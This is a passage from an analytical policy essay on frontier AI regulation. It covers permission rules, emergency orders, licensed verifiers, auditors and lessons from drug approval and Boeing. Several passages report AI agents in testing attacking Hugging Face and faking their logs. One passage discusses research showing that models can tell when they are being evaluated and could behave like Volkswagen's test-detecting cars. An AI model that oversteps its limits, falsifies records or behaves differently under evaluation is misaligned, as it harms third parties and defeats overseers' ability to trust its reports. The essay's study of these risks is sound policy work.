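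Comparing the expected fines supports Branch's concern. For a single violation that lasts 90 days, the federal draft's maximum fine is 90 times California's, so the draft would deter more unless developers were at least 90 times less likely to have to pay. But the draft would let the federal government freeze a state's lawsuit by filing its own, and an administration that wanted to protect developers could then settle for very little.

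The 2025 moratorium would have been much worse for deterrence, because it offered no federal penalties to replace the state ones. Even the threat of preemption weakens the state laws a little. A developer that thinks SB 53 has a 50% chance of being preempted before the developer could be fined will halve the penalty it expects, and will have less reason to build the monitoring systems the law is meant to encourage.

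## Should a developer need permission to train or release a model?

The disclosure laws let a developer release any model if it describes the risks honestly. Under a permission rule, it would first need the government's approval. That could make safety profitable even for a firm that can't cover the harm it might cause. The $50 billion developer wouldn't otherwise spend $1 billion on safeguards, because they would reduce its own expected losses by only $0.25 billion. But suppose its next model would earn $3 billion in profit before a newer one replaced it. If a regulator wouldn't approve the model without the safeguards, the firm would lose that $3 billion by refusing to buy them.

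### Four designs

A government could license the firm itself, as it does with banks and airlines. The firm would have to show that it had competent staff, good security and a sound way of deciding when a model is too dangerous. Once it had the license, the government would have to justify revoking it. The firm would therefore have much more reason to produce safety evidence before it applied than afterward, unless the license needed regular renewal. A firm may also doubt that a regulator would ever revoke its license. Revoking Anthropic's would cut off its customers and could destroy much of the value of a $1.5 trillion company, so the regulator would need smaller penalties for ordinary failures.

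Another design requires approval for each large training run. The developer would have to prove its case before there was a model to test. It could offer results from smaller models, a plan to protect the new one from theft, and rules for stopping if tests during training went badly. Good evidence would let it start on time, which is worth a lot to a firm when a delay would leave billions of dollars of chips idle. This design mainly rewards good security and research on predicting what a model will be able to do.

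If the law required approval for each release instead, the developer could test the finished model. It would still have to prove its case, and each day of review would cost it money. A new model that raised Anthropic's sales by 5% would bring in about $9 million a day, so evidence that shortened the review by 60 days would be worth more than $500 million. But the firm would earn that money by convincing the regulator, which is not quite the same as making the model safe. A refusal would also be very expensive, because the firm would already have paid for the training. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because local officials refused to take part in its evacuation plan.

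The least restrictive design lets a developer release a model unless the government stops it. The government has to prove the danger, so a firm gains little by looking for problems, and anything it finds could become evidence against it. The $50 billion firm would buy the safeguards only if they cut its chance of losing the $3 billion by at least 25 percentage points. If the government rarely used its power, the safeguards could not cut that chance by nearly as much.

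The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, which is common with AI. In that situation, the developer has to wait if it must prove the model is safe, but can go ahead if the government must prove the model is dangerous.

### What the American proposals would do

Most current federal proposals would let developers release models without approval but give the government some power to stop them. The most detailed is the House's FRONTIER Act. To build or operate a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This resembles a license, but the statement covers only the firm's names, offices, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no safety grounds for refusing it. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, which is small for a company like Anthropic that earns that much in about five seconds.

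The bill's real power is the emergency order. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. The order could cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or safeguards. It would work in this way:

- The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
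- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
- A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that with a new finding each time.
- A developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order before a final one.

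The fine for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day. If the order covered all of Anthropic's models, which bring in about $185 million a day, the company would make more by ignoring it and paying the fine. Executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for a willful violation.

An order like this can prevent harm only if the government learns of the danger in time. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until days later, so an emergency order couldn't have stopped the attack. An order might have restricted OpenAI's later tests, but only if the secretary had found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

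Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make models harder to stop. The triggers are similar, though the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department couldn't issue an order itself. It would have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

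The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so it could take away a power states have now without giving the federal government one it could use quickly. If a model had a 1% chance per month of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, each month of litigation would add $10 billion of expected harm.

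There is a respectable argument for having a judge decide whether to stop a model, because an administration could use that power against a company it disliked. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". Under the FRONTIER Act, a 45-day provisional order on all of Anthropic's models would block about $8 billion in sales before any ordinary court review. But Congress could meet most of that concern by having a judge review the order within days. The order could still take effect at once, so that a dangerous model doesn't stay in use during the review.

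*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that the draft bill left out some things the company would eventually like in law. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on state laws. It has also proposed useful rules on security and on models that escape containment, which Hashim considers improvements on the House bill.

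Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune discussed a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The possibility of such a demand would give developers a reason to collect good evidence in advance, even if they did not need approval for each release.

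The senators also considered letting the government block a model. A company would be able to challenge that decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the extent of the power was still under discussion and no text was public. By the end of September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

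Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI Safety Board would have access to a model 45 days before release. The June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary access, so a legal right to it would be a real change. But a right of access does not include the power to approve or block a release. A board that finds a serious problem on day 40 can protect the public only if it or another agency can delay the release.

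Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

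The bill would also ban superintelligence outright. A developer that found a way to make such a system safe would gain nothing from proving it, because it could not get permission whatever the evidence. The sponsors may intend this, if they think no evidence could be good enough. A bigger problem is that the bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor could argue that some products already on sale do that.

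| Proposal | Can a developer release without approval? | Who must make the case? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, unless Commerce orders otherwise | Commerce, at a hearing it runs itself | House bill, not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes, unless a court orders otherwise | Commerce, to a judge, before it can stop a model | Draft under revision |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks | Yes, unless the government blocks it | Possibly the developer, if officials ask for proof | No published text; talks stalled in September |
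| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No | The developer, to a new agency | Announced in September, not passed |

### What happened when drugs needed approval

American drug law once worked much like the lighter AI proposals. Under a 1938 act, a company told the FDA about a new drug and could sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide.

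Kelsey kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but that depended on one reviewer's stubbornness. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so companies couldn't sell a drug until the FDA approved it. They had to prove that it was effective as well as safe.

The economist Sam Peltzman studied the law's effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and concluded that the law accounted for nearly all of the fall. If the FDA had been keeping out mainly useless drugs, the drugs it approved should have been better on average, but Peltzman found little sign of that. He estimated that patients' loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

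Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had been falling since 1959, three years before the law. It also fell in other countries. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Some of the American decline would therefore probably have happened anyway, perhaps because companies had already found the easiest drugs. But regulation seems to have made it a good deal worse.

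Peltzman's data also cover too few years to measure the value of preventing rare disasters. A law that prevented one disaster like thalidomide every 30 years could appear to do only harm for most of that time. The problem would be worse for AI approval, since the catastrophes it is meant to prevent might be rarer and larger.

Complaints about delay eventually led Congress to give the FDA deadlines. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it promised to decide most applications within a fixed time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals then clustered just before the deadlines. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were about five times higher if the FDA had approved it in the two months before its deadline. These drugs were also more likely to need the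 FDA's strongest warning later.

This looks like reviewers rushing to finish, although difficult cases may also take longer to review and cause more problems after approval. The numbers were small, so the true increase in the odds of withdrawal could have been anywhere from about 30% to nearly 28-fold. FDA staff disputed the data. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines.

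A 45-day review of an AI model could have the same problem. Reviewers who found something odd in the last week would have to approve the model despite doubts or refuse it without enough evidence. They could handle such cases better if they were allowed to extend the review for stated reasons, or to approve the model at first only for a small group of vetted customers. Drug companies similarly test a drug on a few dozen people before giving it to thousands.

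### Why regulators prefer to wait

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous model or by delaying a useful one. Suppose a model would bring society $20 billion of benefits a year and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A review that halved that chance would save an expected $5 billion, which would justify delaying the release by up to three months. If the review prevented the catastrophe only one time in five, it would save an expected $2 billion and justify a delay of only about five weeks.

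Regulators are blamed more for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and their families can testify to Congress. Someone who dies because a useful drug arrived a year late usually never hears of the drug. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who then ran the FDA, said he couldn't find a single case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a new drug, while hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count.

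People who know that delay is hurting them can protest. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the agency made it easier for people with deadly diseases to get unproven drugs.

An AI regulator may face the opposite pressure. The companies that lose money from delay are rich and well organized, and millions of customers would notice if the government kept a better model from them. The future victims of a catastrophe don't know that they will be victims. The regulator might therefore approve models too quickly before a disaster, and would probably become as cautious as the FDA, or more so, after one.

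### Can permission rules keep up with AI?

A permission rule must define which models it covers, and most proposals do this by the computing power used in training. That measure goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about an eighth as many in two years, and would fall outside the House bill.

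The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That protects small firms from a growing burden, but it is a mistake if smaller models are becoming more dangerous. A better rule would use computing power only to decide which models need testing, base the need for approval on the test results, and let officials lower the threshold.

Requiring approval only for release also misses the harm a model can do before its developer sells it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Drug regulators faced almost the same problem. While Kelsey was holding up approval of thalidomide, its American distributor gave the drug, supposedly for research, to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. At least 17 American children were born with defects linked to it.

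The 1962 law therefore covered trials too. Today a company must describe a planned drug trial to the FDA and can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, but it needs approval before it can sell the drug. An AI law could copy this arrangement. A developer would give notice before a large training run or risky internal use, with a plan for containing the model, and would need approval only for release. The government would have to object quickly to the early stages, when there is less evidence, while the developer would have to justify releasing the model. A developer could still hide what it was doing, so the agency would also need inspectors.

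### Would licenses protect the biggest firms?

Approval costs money, and a large company can spread the cost over more sales. The drug industry provides some evidence that this puts small companies at a disadvantage. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that FDA regulation after 1962 sharply reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies. The largest companies suffered much less, and may have gained overall because they had fewer competitors.

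Advocates of AI licensing can reply that a rule for frontier developers would cover only firms that already spend enormous amounts. A $20 million safety review would add only 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. But the threshold would have to stay high enough to exempt smaller firms, which conflicts with the need to lower it as small models improve. A government could reduce this conflict by paying for a new firm's first review. The FDA already waives the application fee, now more than $4 million, for a small company's first drug.

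Incumbents could also influence what counts as good evidence. If the regulator adopted tests OpenAI or Anthropic designed, a newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar method might wait longest for approval. The regulator should therefore specify what risk developers have to rule out and let them choose how, though this requires more skill from reviewers.

Expertise may be the hardest thing for the government to acquire. Developers can pay far more than a federal agency, and even they don't fully understand their models. The FDA also had too few reviewers until fees from drug companies paid for more, and its review times then roughly halved. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) found that from 2001 to 2010 the FDA took a median of 322 days to review a new drug, less than its European and Canadian counterparts. But even that pace would be far too slow for AI models, many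 of which have successors within a year.

The House bill's fees would pay only for the register of developers, so Congress would have to fund expert reviewers separately. Without them, an agency would do badly under any of these designs. If it had to approve releases, it would hold up harmless models or approve whatever the developer told it was safe. If it could only stop dangerous releases, it might never know when to act. Putting the burden of proof on the developer at least makes the best-informed party produce the evidence, and a reviewer can reject a poor safety case without being able to build the model.

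### What if foreign rivals don't wait?

The most common objection to permission rules is that if American developers must pause for review, Chinese developers will catch up, and the most powerful models will come from firms with weaker safeguards.

How much of their lead developers would lose depends on whether they need permission to train a model or to release it. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A 60-day review before release would cut their lead in the market to about four months, but the loss wouldn't grow with each model, because they could train the next one while they waited. They could also use the finished model for their own research if the law allowed that. A 60-day wait before every training run would be more damaging, because a developer that trained three successive models, each building on the last, could lose six months.

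An American approval rule could also apply to foreign firms that sell in the United States, as drug approval does. China's experience shows that a country can require permission for AI products and still have competitive developers. Since 2023 it has required developers of many public chatbots to undergo a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, and in practice they generally need the regulator's consent before launch. Those rules are mostly about political content, so they don't show that China would slow down for safety.

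Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to deal with. Once a foreign developer publishes one, no American order can recall it. If it gives terrorists the same help with a virus as an American model would, delaying the American model prevents little extra harm. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model. American developers therefore couldn't excuse themselves simply by pointing to a foreign model that reveals the same information.

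The argument is weaker for models that might escape control. An American agent that hacks into hospitals does the same harm whether or not a Chinese developer has a similar one, and a second dangerous model adds to the risk. Slower releases could even help the United States keep its lead, since rivals learn from each released model and can train their own models on its answers. A review that also checked security would make the models harder to steal.

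Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development abroad. Their ban depends more on stopping development abroad than the lighter proposals do. A country can take 60 days to check its models and still stay ahead of a rival that doesn't, but it will lose its lead if it stops for good while the rival continues.

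## Who should check the developers?

A government that wants to approve AI models, or to stop dangerous ones, needs a reliable account of what the models can do. So do investors who read a developer's risk report and courts deciding whether a developer followed its own safety framework. That account now comes mostly from the developer. Government inspectors or private auditors could provide it instead. How far anyone can trust them depends on who pays them, who picks them, who sees their findings and who suffers if they wrongly pass a model.

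| | Government inspector | Private auditor | The developer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Who chooses the checker? | The agency | Usually the developer | The developer |
| Who sees the results? | The agency, and the public if the law requires it | The developer, and anyone else the law names | Whoever the developer tells |
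| Who suffers for a false pass? | Rarely anyone | The auditor, if it loses clients, a lawsuit or its license | The developer, if someone finds out |

The developer knows its models best and can test them every day, but a bad result costs it money. Government inspectors don't have that conflict of interest, and there is good evidence that they can make firms safer. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by about 9% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. But those inspectors looked for hazards they already understood, such as unguarded machines, and nobody has a comparable checklist for AI.

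A government can also make an industry pay for inspectors without letting companies choose them or replace a strict one. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. It stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and normally reassigns them within seven years.

### When polluters chose their auditors

The best evidence on private auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

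Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Of 473 plants, they left 240 under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
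- Engineers went back to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of plants broke the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings were false passes. The new rules reduced false passes by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

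The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate drop, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The board rather than the auditors had the power to punish plants, and it was most likely to act against extreme polluters.

Honest information may matter more than more frequent inspections. In a related experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists found that roughly doubling government inspections at randomly chosen Gujarat plants hardly reduced pollution. Officials were already visiting the plants they suspected most, so the additional inspections mostly turned up small violations.

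The audit experiment changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements would also be harder to use for AI. A second engineer can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about what it can do.

American companies choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen approved misleading accounts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by restricting non-audit work, requiring a board committee to hire the auditor, and creating a body to inspect auditors. In 2023 that body found that 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence for some part of the auditor's opinion. It tends to pick risky audits, so the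 overall rate is probably lower, but two decades of supervision haven't eliminated poorly supported audits.

### Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. It used to appoint these engineers individually. From 2009, it let Boeing select and manage them in a unit that grew to about 1,500 people, while an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised the unit.

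The FAA eventually delegated most of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing, including the safety assessment of MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers and limited it to moving the tail's stabilizer 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let a single faulty sensor trigger it.

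The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. After the two crashes that also led to the shareholder suit, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

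The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who answered said they felt undue pressure.

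The FAA also showed poor judgment. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can act without the pilots' command. The FAA has to approve the manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf and give them advisers inside the agency. It can't delegate approval of critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with these employees' work. In 2024 an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's arrangements still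 left room for retaliation against them.

AI developers check themselves with less supervision than Boeing had. OpenAI's own staff decided that the safeguards in its framework didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, and no government engineer had to agree. The 2020 law suggests at least one cheap improvement, which is to give a developer's safety testers a named official they can talk to without going through a manager.

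### A market for regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private companies to do much more of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that government set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators could write rules, demand data and inspect their clients. They would compete to find the cheapest way of meeting the target, and the government would revoke the license of any that missed it.

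Hadfield and Clark argue that officials can't write detailed rules quickly enough or hire enough experts, and that an industry that regulates itself has no right to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their system leaves that decision to elected governments and lets private firms work out the methods.

Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, as Gujarat's plants did with auditors. Suppose a regulator has five clients that each pay it $20 million a year. If it fails one, that client leaves and takes its $20 million a year, but if it falsely passes the client, it risks its license and all $100 million. A regulator that cared only about money would give the false pass unless it saw at least a 20% chance of losing the license. If the government assigned the clients instead, failing one would cost the regulator nothing, and even a small chance of losing the license would be enough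 to deter a false pass.

Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to measure outcomes and catch lenient regulators. That could work for self-driving cars, which have accidents often enough to measure, but catastrophes are too rare to show whether a regulator is reducing the risk. The government would have to track near misses and repeat some of the regulators' tests, so it would still need its own technical staff.

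### The House plan for licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes part of this idea. It would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and require the biggest developers to hire one. Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, welcomes a competitive market in verifiers. OpenAI supports the bill too, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill hasn't passed. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor.

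Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, only "very large" frontier developers need an IVO. The IVO judges whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. It reports at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer has less opportunity to get a bad report softened.

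The bill's standard of adequacy weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, so an IVO must also estimate how much good a model will do. Safety engineers aren't especially qualified to judge that.

If an IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO then has a week to judge whether that is enough. The bill sets no fine for a developer that declines to make the changes, though the Commerce Department might be able to require them by regulation. The $1 million daily fines are for failures such as not hiring an IVO or not giving it access. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary, who can issue an emergency order.

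To get a license, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry. Commerce would write conflict-of-interest rules requiring IVOs to report their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts. But the developer still hires the IVO, and the bill doesn't limit how long they can work together. Commerce could order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. If it chose which findings to recheck at random and assigned the work to a different IVO, these assessments would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

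An IVO would lose its license if its plan was misleading, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The bill bars IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in their reports. It sets no fine for doing so, but lying to federal officials is already a crime.

Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO that had given a false pass only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost only its computers couldn't sue the IVO. This immunity matters less than it seems to, because an IVO with $100 million in assets could pay for only a tiny part of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Without the immunity, perhaps few organizations would want the job. But it makes losing the license the main penalty for carelessness, so the government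 has to be willing to revoke licenses.

The U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft contained nearly the same immunity, but the sponsors changed much of the rest.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
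| What the IVO checks | Whether the developer follows the law and its framework, and whether its safeguards are adequate | Mainly adequacy; a separate outside auditor checks compliance with the framework |
| When the duty starts | One year after the law passes | One year after Commerce licenses the first IVO that can take clients, at the earliest |
| License lost if verified models prove inadequate | Yes | Yes, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer didn't fix it |
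| Deadline for reporting an imminent catastrophe | Seven days, to attorneys general | 72 hours, to the commerce secretary |
| Federal funding | Up to $100 million a year for the supervising agency | No sum named |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

The new exception on licenses is an improvement. Under the June draft, an IVO that found a serious flaw in a client it had already approved would have put its own license at risk by reporting it. Under the July bill, reporting the flaw and recommending a proper fix is the IVO's best protection.

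The higher thresholds are harder to defend. A developer with $4 billion in revenue over three years would need only the annual compliance audit required of every developer above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. The auditor needs no license and checks only whether the developer follows its own framework. The July bill would also indefinitely bar states from imposing new audit duties on developers.

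### Illinois and California

That could displace an Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first in the United States to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy lobbying by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

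From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year to report whether they have substantially complied with the Illinois act. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety procedures to showing that they work.

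Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the bill stood before final passage, the developer writes its own safety framework, as in California, and can promise little. The bill forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can replace a strict auditor the following year, so the auditor still has a reason to please it.

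Illinois doesn't license auditors either. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have created a voluntary certification for AI developers and given certified developers protection in court. Depending on the version, a certified developer would have had a defense to suits over injuries and property damage, or a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The bill didn't become law.

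The protection would have given the firms that most need an incentive little reason to seek a strict certifier. Suppose a certificate blocked every claim against the $50 billion developer. Without safeguards, the firm has a 1% chance of losing everything, so the certificate is worth at most $0.5 billion to it, and it wouldn't spend $1 billion on safeguards to get one. Only a firm worth at least $100 billion would, and negligence law would already make a firm that size buy the safeguards if courts accepted them as reasonable care.

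The $50 billion firm would find a lenient certifier much more attractive, because it could avoid both the $1 billion cost and the lawsuits. The victims of a false pass would then lose their claim. The best argument for SB 813 is that juries are unpredictable, and with a clear standard developers would know what they had to do. But the government could publish such a standard without letting developers choose who decides whether they have met it.

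### Can anyone audit a model yet?

These auditors may not know what to look for. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods. If a developer can't measure a capability that its own framework depends on, an outside auditor may do no better.

Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Volkswagen's diesel cars used this kind of recognition to deceive regulators for years, even though the regulators had good instruments. The cars detected the official emissions test and reduced their emissions during it, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the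 legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers had to program this deception, but a model might learn it without anyone intending that.

An audit that gives false confidence could be worse than no audit, because customers and officials may become less careful once a model has passed. The FRONTIER Act increases this risk. Before Commerce licenses an IVO, it must find that every element of the IVO's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable safety. An official under pressure to get the system running might approve plans that don't work. An honest official might instead conclude that nobody can meet the test yet. The duty to hire an IVO might then never take effect, because it starts only after the first license is issued.

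But much of what an auditor does requires no new science. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether the published results match the records and whether warnings reached the board. An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could have noticed if the company was leaving incidents out of its public disclosures, as California alleges it did. Security specialists have also long tested whether intruders could steal valuable files, and that experience applies to model weights.

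The records have to be trustworthy, though. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight starts too late unless records are made as events happen and verification is truly independent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked some of their logs, so a developer also needs to store its records where its models can't change them.

Inspectors have worked before the science was settled. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting American boilers in 1866, almost fifty years before engineers agreed on a national boiler code. But Hartford had two advantages that an IVO would lack. Boilers exploded often enough for its inspectors to learn the causes, and Hartford had to pay when a boiler it insured blew up.

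AI auditors could learn from near misses instead, but only if developers have to show them every incident. They could also examine a sample of what a model does for real customers, with protections for their privacy, rather than rely on tests the model may recognize. A small team at West Virginia University similarly helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road.

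Compliance audits are therefore worth requiring now, and Illinois could have started them sooner than 2028. Judging whether a developer's safeguards are good enough is harder. Auditors should still try, partly because they will learn faster with access to the models. But instead of issuing a simple pass, they should report what they tested and which dangers they couldn't rule out. Legislatures shouldn't protect developers from lawsuits on the basis of a favorable audit opinion while the tests behind it are this weak.

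For now, an honest auditor would often have to report that it can't tell whether a model is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could generally keep using and selling that model, because the government can stop the developer only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.

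## When can rival developers cooperate on safety?

A developer that can't tell whether its model is safe could hold it back without a government order. But its customers might then buy from a rival that had taken the same risk, and the public would be little safer. The developer would lose much less if its rivals held back too. Whether the firms can arrange this depends on how much each would gain by breaking the agreement and, in the United States, on whether antitrust law allows them to make one.

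### Why caution can be a losing move

Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem. Every firm would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners.

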